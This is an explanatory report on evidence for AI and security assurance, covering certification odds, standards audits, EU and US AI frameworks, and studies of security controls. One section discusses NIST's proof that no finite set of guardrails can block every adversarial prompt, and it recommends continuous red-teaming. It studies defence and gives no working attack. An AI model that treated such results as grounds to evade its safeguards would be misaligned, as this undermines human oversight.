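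The certificate's value depends mainly on how often unsound vendors fail. Without a certificate, the odds that a vendor is sound are 3 to 7, or a 30% chance. If 90% of sound vendors and 60% of unsound ones pass, a certificate multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to 39%. If only 10% of unsound vendors pass, it multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the chance to 79%. Passing every sound vendor would make little difference. If 60% of unsound vendors still passed, the chance that a certified vendor is sound would rise only from 39% to 42%.

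In the 60% row, lacking the certificate is more informative than having it. Only one in ten uncertified vendors is sound, so a buyer might reasonably require the certificate first and then ask for test results. That approach assumes that nearly all sound vendors are certified. If the cost deterred small firms with good tools, and only half of sound vendors held the certificate, a certified vendor would have a 26% chance of being sound, slightly lower than the chance for a vendor picked at random.

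The first row may be close to the truth when a buyer uses an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to judge whether a tool misses emergencies. The auditor does not examine that, so vendors with good and bad tools could pass at nearly the same rate. Companies that run their security well may also test their models well, but if 80% of the unsound vendors passed, the chance that a certified vendor is sound would still be about 33%, barely above the starting point. The same certificate could be much more informative for a claim about information security.

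A buyer cannot infer the crucial figure from the share of applicants who fail. Organisations get time to fix the problems auditors find, so nearly all persistent applicants may eventually pass. Some of them will have become sound along the way, in which case certification has worked by improving vendors rather than sorting them. Lax auditing would produce the same low failure rate, so it matters how auditors behave in practice.

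### NIST's proof and the check made once

The mathematical result that NIST announced in June 2026 is about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, asks whether any set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns how long a computer program has to be to produce a given text.

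The proof treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof holds. It then goes as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since an attacker can always lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Pick a large number, *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
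3. Suppose the checker could verify this for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*, which is far less than *n* when *n* is large. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

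So no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST describes the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust".

That conclusion goes further than the four steps. The true statements in the proof are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The theorem would apply even to a filter that refused every message, and such a filter would let no attack through. Deriving a successful attack from the theorem requires a further assumption about how guardrails decide what to block. The conclusion is still plausible, because Vassilev also cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

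The main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than potential adversarial prompts. Because of this length limit, a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle, but according to Vassilev, Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt that fits.

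*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives a related limit from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, can still be decidable. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about a particular program.

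Vassilev's proof does not show how to construct successful prompts or how hard they are to find. It also has little bearing on the housing association's main worry, because a tenant who reports a smell of gas is not trying to fool the tool. The association can still estimate the tool's miss rate on ordinary messages by checking a sample of them.

The result is a reason not to rely on a one-time security check. If the vendor evaluated attacks on its tool in March under Measure 2.7 and found none that worked, this shows only that the testers did not find a working attack that month. NIST recommends that organisations run red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) continuously, update the guardrails whenever the teams find a weakness, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers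 have.

These are all processes, so the result strengthens the case for standards that require repeated checks, though not for a certificate alone. An auditor who visits once a year could confirm that a red team exists even if it has found nothing for months. The association would learn more by asking how many new attacks the team found last quarter, how many days the vendor took to block each one, and what happened when one got through.

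## What close readings of the standards have found

Auditors normally accept a standard as written and check whether an organisation meets it. Some researchers instead assume that an organisation meets every requirement, then examine the text to find what could still go wrong. Others start from the properties they want an AI system to have and look for requirements that would produce evidence of them.

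Neither method can show how often a conforming organisation has an insecure network or a bad model, because organisations often do more than a standard requires and sometimes do less.

### Three US security standards

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues used the first method on three US security standards. Publication 1075, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), covers government agencies that hold federal tax records. PCI DSS covers businesses that handle card payments, and CIP 007-6 covers the computer systems that run the North American electricity grid. A grid operator that violates CIP 007-6 can be fined up to $1 million a day.

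The six researchers had worked in digital security for an average of 14 years. Each read the IRS document independently, line by line, and logged every phrase that could lead to a security problem if an organisation followed it as written. They compared notes and kept only the issues that everyone accepted. Their agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.815, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.8 high. Groups of three and four then read the other two standards and scored about 0.8 on each. *How to Hack Compliance* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on their methods, adds that they dropped disputed issues to save time, so they may have lost a few real ones.

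They rated how likely each issue was to cause trouble and how much damage it could do, then combined the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

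Just over half of the issues (76) were processes that lacked necessary detail. The card standard, for instance, requires businesses to fix the weaknesses that a penetration test reveals, but it sets no deadline and makes nobody responsible. Another 45 issues could lead directly to a data breach. For example, the IRS document explains how to restore a backup after an attack but doesn't require technicians to check whether the attacker infected the backup. The wording was ambiguous in 24 cases, and the last three issues were controls that nobody could enforce, such as rules on badges and guards for people who handle tax records at home.

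In a few cases, following a standard could make security worse. The IRS made staff change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. Under the card standard, assessors carried out extra checks on automated monitoring if a business used it, so a business that feared a fine had a reason not to use it.

### What the experts confirmed

Stevens and colleagues asked four compliance experts to check 49 of the issues. Two worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, one represented a member of the council that runs the card standard, and one had helped write the grid standards. All four had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, which supports reading them so literally.

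The experts confirmed 36 issues, meaning they had seen the problem or its effects in practice. They thought ten more could plausibly occur and rejected three. By standard, they confirmed 17 of the 20 IRS issues they checked and 18 of the 20 card issues, but only one of the nine grid issues.

The grid expert may have been protective of a standard he had helped write. He also had good reason for his doubts, because CIP 007-6 belongs to a series and other documents in it provide some of the missing protection. The researchers had deliberately read each document on its own. They had also prioritized the most serious issues when choosing what to check, so experts may not confirm a similar share of the other 99.

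In one of the rejected issues, the researchers had warned that the IRS document does not protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse and dependants. The New York experts disagreed because the city encrypts entire tax records, which they considered standard practice. But this encryption went beyond the IRS document's requirements, so an outsider who knew only that another agency complied could not tell whether that agency encrypted its records too.

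The owners of the standards reacted differently. The working group on the next version of the card standard had already extended its rules from the part of the network that holds card data to the whole network, as the researchers had recommended. The grid expert promised to raise the findings at future working groups, although the next revision was years away. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. The organisations that catalogue software flaws declined to list the issues because a compliance standard is not software.

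NIST was more receptive and offered to use the findings in future revisions. It had a direct interest because about half of the 81 issues found in the IRS document were in a section the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's own catalogue, SP 800-53. The sepsis team's university must follow SP 800-171, a subset of that catalogue. NIST has revised SP 800-53 since the IRS copied it, so the university may or may not have inherited the same faults.

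### How much of this applies to ISO/IEC 27001

Stevens and colleagues did not audit ISO/IEC 27001, so their count of 148 issues is no guide to how many they would have found in it. Their method also suits it less well. The three US standards mostly specify what organisations must do, which makes perfect compliance fairly easy to picture. Under ISO/IEC 27001, organisations choose their own controls, so two of them could comply perfectly with very different levels of security.

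This flexibility avoids some of the faults in the US standards. A vendor that considered regular password changes harmful would not have to impose them. Vague wording is a shared problem, though. The IRS document calls for a review of access rules after any "significant change" but does not define the term, so a reviewer could dismiss every change as insignificant. ISO/IEC 27001 uses much the same undefined term to determine when an organisation must repeat its risk assessment.

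The IRS document does not require agencies to check backups before restoring them, so every agency that does only what it requires will restore them unchecked. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the result depends on how good the vendor's risk assessment is, which nobody can judge by reading the standard. A vendor that identifies infected backups as a risk has to treat that risk or formally accept it, but one that overlooks it may remain exposed.

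### Two comparisons of AI frameworks

Nobody appears to have published a line-by-line audit of this kind for the AI frameworks. The nearest equivalents are two comparisons from 2026, which describe what each framework covers rather than what could go wrong under it.

In July, Papakonstantinou and colleagues read the published documents for ten AI governance instruments and scored each instrument as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. They chose examples of different types, such as laws, management system standards and benchmarks. Four of the ten appear below. HELM Safety is a Stanford University benchmark that tests language models directly.

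| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Lifecycle | Market signal | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| HELM Safety | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |

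Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that the instruments are strong on process governance and risk management, but that "outcome assurance is absent". They mean that no instrument requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves, so their conclusion does not confirm that the frameworks produce only process evidence. If the repairs tool never missed an emergency but saved the housing association no time or money, it would fail their test, even though catching emergencies is what matters most to a tenant with a gas leak. They score HELM Safety "none" for impact, although it consists entirely of test results.

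The verdict therefore depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the instruments were built for managing risk or complying with rules, and do not count the missing evidence of benefit as a flaw in any one of them. Some of the scores are debatable. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, gets "none" as a market signal, yet a vendor can advertise its certificate and a buyer can ask to see it. The paper describes eight dimensions but its table has only seven, and the reasons for the scores are in a separate annex. The paper also argues for a new kind of certification that would supply what the scoring found missing, so its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has a position to defend. None of this makes the central finding wrong, but that finding is about benefit, and ISO/IEC 27001 was not among the ten instruments scored.

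In August, Dhiman set out to let a company keep one set of records for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act. Dhiman extracted the main concepts from the three texts and from commentary on them, then sorted these concepts into eight areas, such as data governance and human oversight. The texts overlap a good deal. All three call for risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers throughout a system's life.

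Mapping the AI Act to ISO/IEC 42001 cannot remove some differences between them. The Act is binding law and applies to particular AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and applies to an organisation's management system. Dhiman calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". The Act and the standard also treat risk differently. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, so a hospital's triage model can be high-risk in law even if tests suggest that it rarely does harm. Dhiman recommends recording both the legal classification and the test result instead of letting a good result override the classification.

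That warning depends much less on Dhiman's criteria, because anyone can check the legal status of the three texts. The eight areas are more subjective, because Dhiman sorted the material alone, whereas Stevens and colleagues could compare independent readings. Dhiman also acknowledges that the scheme still needs testing in real organisations.

### Why the EU wanted more than ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company can show that it meets these requirements by following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews each one before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system complying with such a standard is presumed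 to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities that disagree have to prove that the system doesn't meet them.

The Commission prefers to build on international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 was already available. But it found that the standard's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a new standard to provide presumption of conformity.

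The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had set out the underlying problem in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief observes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act exists to protect individuals. For example, if the repairs-tool vendor buys insurance against claims over missed gas leaks, it reduces its own financial risk, but the tenants are in as much danger as before.

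This criticism is less damaging to ISO/IEC 42001 than to ISO/IEC 27001, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people. But its certificate still covers the organisation, whereas the JRC wanted standards that follow a product from its first design to its use by customers, with requirements clear enough to check.

It also said that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot be a basis for presumption of conformity. That excludes the AI RMF in its present form. The JRC was more positive about the ISO/IEC 27000 family and expected some of its controls to be useful for the cybersecurity of AI systems.

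The JRC wanted standards that require companies to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate, and that their safety measures work when tested. It did not ask for one accuracy threshold for all high-risk systems, which it thought might be impossible. Such standards would be a big improvement on Map 1.5 in the AI RMF. The repairs-tool vendor could still propose a limit of one missed emergency in 500, but it would have to defend that figure with evidence.

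### What the EU has so far

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The first to be finished was EN 18286, the quality management standard, which fills the role ISO/IEC 42001 might have had. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC, which are leading the work, adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the publication of its reference on 19 October.

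CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is therefore largely about process, although it is aimed at the right law. The standards on accuracy and robustness should be more informative about how well a system works. The standards bodies sent a draft of the risk management standard to their national members for comment in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

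ISO/IEC 42001 may still become a European standard. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives a planned publication date of January 2028. Publication alone would not give companies a presumption of conformity, which requires a reference in the Official Journal.

The slow progress has already affected the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lists the late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Dhiman notes that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

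How openly the standards bodies work is also disputed. On 27 November, the EU's ombudsman asked the European Commission to improve transparency, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, according to the Commission's reply to the inquiry. This matters for assurance because the people who write a harmonised standard help decide how much evidence is enough.

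### US states that reward the use of a framework

Some US states have been more willing to accept the existing frameworks. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business sued over a data breach a defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

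Texas's 2025 AI law similarly gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for a defence, but Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that adopted a framework to qualify for that defence can therefore no longer rely on it.

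The argument for these laws is that they give businesses an incentive to improve their security. A small business cannot easily predict what security measures a court would consider reasonable, and a named framework gives it something definite to aim for. The promise of a legal defence may persuade it to spend more on security. Even if some businesses with security programmes remain insecure, lawmakers need only believe that more businesses will set up programmes, and that this will prevent enough breaches to justify limiting the rights of people whose data leaks anyway.

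That is a reasonable policy argument, but a buyer learns little from it about any particular vendor, which needs the defence only after its security has failed.

### Choi's case against using NIST's frameworks as a legal standard

Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), argues that NIST's frameworks cannot define due care, the level of care the law expects of a reasonable organisation. To be useful in court, a standard of care has to separate careful from careless conduct. NIST's frameworks "do not dictate any particular set of conduct", Choi writes, so a company can adopt one without making real changes. Choi argues that the company usually just produces documents to justify what it already does.

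Two companies that both place themselves in Tier 1 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework need not have anything measurable in common, and a company's tier does not indicate how likely its systems are to fail. Choi also doubts that ignoring the frameworks is a sign of carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that organisations that ignore them do worse.

Choi thinks NIST now avoids firm requirements because it tried to write stricter software standards in the 1970s and 1980s and learned that experts do not agree on what good software development is. Choi does not blame incompetence or, for the most part, industry pressure. NIST spent years on detailed rules for the programming language COBOL, but programmers then moved to newer languages such as C. When it tried to standardise software testing, it could list types of test but recommend little more than that each vendor write its own test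 plan. Federal agencies ended up with extra paperwork and no clear evidence of better software.

NIST did succeed with narrower tasks. It certified COBOL compilers (programs that turn COBOL code into instructions a computer can run) and products that used a particular encryption method. These certificates were informative because a tester could check whether the component did what its specification required.

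Choi's argument works better against the AI RMF than against Ohio's law. To use the defence in Ohio, a business must have complied with its own written programme, and a court can check that. If the repairs-tool vendor had a breach because it left two former contractors' accounts open, against its own rules, it might well lose its defence. Legal scholars also disagree about how much consensus there is on data security. Choi cites William McGeveran, who sees broad agreement among security experts on the core of what organisations should do to protect data. It would be hard to make the same claim about preventing an AI system from making dangerous mistakes.

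Choi does not expect a new agency to solve the problem, because it would face the same lack of consensus. Choi instead advises lawmakers to allow for a wide range of accepted practices. But Choi sees "real promise" in the AI benchmarks, test data and metrics that NIST has said it wants to develop, if NIST completes them.

In June 2026, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems themselves meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. The assurance this provides will depend on whether the state sets objectives that a bad system would fail.

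## Whether certified organisations have fewer security incidents

How much a standard improves security depends on whether adopting it makes an organisation take security seriously, as well as on how precise the standard is. The housing association therefore wants to know whether vendors with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate leak data less often than similar vendors without one. There is little direct evidence. According to Özmen and colleagues, researchers have mainly studied why organisations adopt the standard and what stops them. Most of the studies below examine related subjects, such as individual controls, other certificates or share prices.

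### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing breach counts at certified and uncertified vendors could make certification look useless, or even harmful, when it actually reduces breaches. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, warns that simple statistical relationships between security and harm lead to spurious results.

One reason is that firms often improve their security because of an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that was not known to have been attacked. It then compared the security products that both groups had in 2018 and 2022.

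In 2018 the two groups were almost identical. Their products covered an average of about 1.5 of the five functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. By 2022 the average was 2.42 for the attacked group and 1.93 for the other. In four core categories of product, including firewalls and access management, the attacked group rose from 1.31 to 1.91 while the other group hardly changed. A researcher who saw only the 2022 data would find that the attacked organisations had broader security, and might wrongly conclude that broader security leads to attacks.

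Attackers also prefer some targets to others. A payments company with a million customers has more reason than a small plumbing firm to get a certificate, and criminals have more reason to attack it. Size alone can outweigh the effect of good security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of research on security controls, cites a study of web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of additional security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

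Reported incidents also depend on how many break-ins a vendor detects. A vendor with good logs that suffers ten break-ins and notices eight will report more incidents than one with poor logs that suffers twenty and notices five, even though the first vendor is safer. If certification led vendors to improve their logging, their reported incidents could rise for a year or two.

All three problems make certification look less effective than it is, but other biases make it look more effective. The same review describes a finding that 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) paid the ransom, against 81 per cent of those without it. An extra login step has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files, so the difference probably arises because companies that use it also tend to keep good backups. Similarly, the effects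 of other precautions that careful companies take could be mistaken for an effect of certification.

### Certificates and technical security

Toftegaard, a security researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), studied how ISO/IEC 27001 certification affects the technical security of Norway's electricity grid operators. According to the NTNU staff page *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, the analysis predicts a significant improvement for small operators, is inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicates a negative effect for large ones.

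A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a small operator with no security specialist may gain a lot when certification requires it to list its systems and decide who can log in to them. A large operator probably did that years ago, and certification might take its engineers away from technical work to write documents. But large operators might also seek certification because their networks are harder to secure, in which case the certificate would not be the cause. Norway is small, so dividing its operators into three groups probably leaves few in each.

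The result for small operators is mildly encouraging for the repairs-tool vendor, which has thirty staff. However, it concerns technical security rather than incidents, and an electricity grid is very different from a housing app. Toftegaard's doctoral thesis concluded that compliance strategies should include both managerial and technical requirements and should vary with the size of the organisation, whereas the clauses of ISO/IEC 27001 are the same for everyone.

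Technical requirements do not guarantee a secure system either, because someone has to test them properly. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) examined the scans that online businesses use to show they meet the payment card standard, PCI DSS. The researchers ran several scanners on a test website with known flaws. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws detectable from outside, but missed that the site sent sensitive information without encryption. The researchers could also pass some scans while leaving serious flaws in place, including a remotely accessible database.

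### Six basic controls in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to deal with the timing problem, though it studies controls rather than certificates. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey of firms with more than ten employees, carried out in 2020 and 2021. The survey asked which of 20 security measures each firm had, and whether the firm had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

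Gandal and colleagues picked out six measures that are fairly easy to adopt:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- software that detects malware
- operating systems and applications that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption of data, files and email

In a simple regression, firms with all six controls were about 10 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack than similar firms without them. This result is misleading because many of those firms had presumably either added the controls after an attack or been attractive targets.

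To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to have the controls but has no other connection with whether they suffer an incident. If such a variable exists, it works a little like a coin toss that gave some firms more controls than others.

Their instrument was a guidance document that Israel's cyber directorate issued in June 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. The analysis covers only the 993 surveyed firms that knew about the guidance. Of these, 384 reported that they had fully implemented it, and the other 609 had implemented it partly or not at all.

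After adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet, firms that had fully implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls. The published estimates imply that these firms were also 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the extra controls explain that whole difference, then:

effect of having all six controls = −5.8 ÷ 15.4 = −0.38, or a fall of 38 percentage points

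The riskiest firms are large, earn high revenues, sell online and use cloud services. The model gives them an 80 per cent chance of an incident in a year without all six controls. Subtracting 38 points leaves 42 per cent. That is a large benefit, and a competent IT department could put most of the controls in place within a few months.

### How far to trust the 38 points

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 22 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. Gandal and colleagues call the result statistically significant with a p-value of 0.09, but the more common threshold is 0.05. The result meets that threshold only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. When they used the number of controls instead, they found that having 18 of the 20 controls rather than 13 reduced the riskiest firms'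 chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent, with similar uncertainty.

In the model, adopting the six controls also lowers every firm's chance of an incident by the same 38 percentage points. A firm with none of the risk factors starts at 26 per cent, so the controls would take it to minus 12 per cent. That reduction therefore cannot be right for the safest firms.

Implementing the guidance works as an instrument only if it is strongly linked to the controls and affects incidents only through them. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of the link, is about 26, well above the traditional minimum of 10. The second condition is harder to show. The raw incident rates can be interpreted in two ways.

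| Share of firms that had to handle an attack | Fully implemented the guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Did not have all six | 38% | 41% |

Among firms with all six controls, those that had implemented the guidance had far fewer incidents. Gandal and colleagues think this is because these firms had probably adopted the controls early, while many of the others added them after an attack.

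But the guidance is more than 140 pages long, and a firm that worked through it may also have trained its staff better or responded faster to warnings. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they think it reasonable to assume that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt precautions. If vigilance also helps in other ways, the 38 points overstate the effect of the controls. Firms with all six controls also had 18 of the 20 measures on average, against 13 for the rest, so some of the benefit may come from the other measures.

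Gandal and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw in the instrument, which is that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack. They calculate that this would make the controls look less effective than they are. The two flaws bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the survey data are not enough to tell which bias is larger.

The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that staff had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. The firms described their own controls, and nobody inspected them. Gandal and colleagues call for direct observation of both controls and attacks.

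Even with these reservations, the study makes it more likely than not that basic security measures prevent incidents. Whether certification also prevents them is uncertain, because a certified vendor may have left out some of the six controls. A buyer who wants the benefit the Israeli study measured should ask about the six controls by name.

### A control can be present and still not work

Even a list of controls does not show how well they work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) brought together 18 studies of real organisations, eleven from industry and seven by academics, and concluded that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Both authors are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they use, but the finding does not depend on that data alone.

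Multi-factor authentication is the clearest example. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, it reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link with insurance claims of the eleven measures tested. One explanation is that organisations roll it out unevenly. If the vendor's staff all use it but an old administrator account does not, an attacker can still get in through that account. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers than the average email user.

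The most consistent predictors of security incidents were how much of an organisation's system was exposed to the internet and how quickly it installed security updates. In Coalition's data, policyholders with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

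An auditor could examine any of this under ISO/IEC 27001, and a good one would. But the Statement of Applicability records whether a control is in place, and the review found that kind of yes-or-no answer less informative. The housing association could learn more by asking how many days the vendor took to install each of its last ten critical updates.

### US hospitals

US hospitals are a useful comparison because several studies have examined them. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), as reported by Gandal and colleagues, found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. The same pattern would also appear if hospitals spend money after a breach, so the finding does not necessarily support spending less.

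Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated the two kinds of spending and modelled how the risk of a breach changed over time. Hospitals that had invested before suffering any breach were less likely to have a later one. Hajizada and colleagues add that these early investments were more cost-effective and led to lower costs for notifying patients. Hospitals that invest early may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

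The hospital research that comes closest to studying certification concerns a US scheme to encourage the use of electronic health records. Hospitals attested that they had met a required standard of "meaningful use", which included protecting patients' data. Researchers matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups.

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
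|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement the following year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link found | No link found |

The early rise in accidental breaches might mean that staff made mistakes with unfamiliar software, or that hospitals became better at noticing mistakes they had always made. Either way, a study that stopped after a year would have been misleading about accidental breaches. Protection against outsiders improved early and then levelled off. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is renewed through repeated outside audits, which might sustain the improvement better than an attestation does, but the hospital data cannot show whether they do.

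The result gives the housing association a reason to ask which kind of leak a certificate is supposed to prevent, such as an employee selling tenants' addresses or a stranger guessing a password.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92 per cent

The most impressive figure for any security certificate comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014. It is much narrower than ISO/IEC 27001 and covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, describes the basic level as a verified self-assessment. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers check a sample of the organisation's systems. Organisations must renew their certificates every year.

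In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. Clark presented this as proof that the scheme works, and attributed it to "recent insurance data" without naming an insurer. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), repeats the figure, but for organisations with the scheme's "controls in place", which is not quite the same as being certified. An earlier figure of 80 per cent came from the NCSC's annual review for 2023, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

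Insurance claims are a good measure in one respect, because a company usually claims only when it has lost money. But the two groups of policyholders are hard to compare, because they may differ in size, industry and type of policy. The review of 18 studies cites an insurance analysis in which revenue was the best predictor of claims.

Certified policyholders may have been less likely to claim anyway. CyberSmart explains that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often at no charge. A four-person design studio might receive such a policy without wanting one, while a company that buys cyber insurance probably believes it is at risk. To take invented numbers, if 2 in 1,000 such studios and 25 in 1,000 such companies claimed in a year, the certified group would make 92 per cent fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. The real policyholders may be much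 more alike. To find out, a researcher would need claim rates for firms of the same size and industry with the same cover, preferably before and after certification.

Organisations that choose certification are also unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than 5 million that were eligible. This group of less than 1 per cent is likely to include many firms that already took security seriously, and others that needed the certificate for a government contract. A scheme that reaches so few organisations could hardly have changed the national total of cyber attacks, which weakens the common argument against it that UK attacks were at record highs at the time.

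A laboratory study that invented four company networks reached an even higher figure. Its researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of these, 137 could have affected at least one of the networks, and the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* explains that this overstates the protection because the study assumed that companies install updates promptly, which they often do not. Attackers also do not choose vulnerabilities at random, and they exploit only about 5 per cent of the known ones.

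Cyber Essentials very probably prevents some attacks, because it requires specific technical measures of the kind that the Israeli study supports. However, the 92 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, and it can't be applied to ISO/IEC 27001, which has different requirements and often different customers.

### Share prices

Some researchers have studied share prices instead of incidents. If investors believe that certification makes a company safer, its share price should rise when the certification is announced. Özmen and colleagues describe two studies of ISO/IEC 27001, covering 32 and 25 companies, that found no significant benefit. A study of 111 announcements found that share prices rose. Another study, of 143 US-listed firms, found gains in profitability and labour productivity.

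In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that share prices did significantly worse than expected around 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications, but better than expected around 145 Cyber Essentials awards. ISO/IEC 27001 is more demanding, so it would be odd if it made companies less secure while Cyber Essentials made them safer, and share prices may therefore be a poor measure of security.

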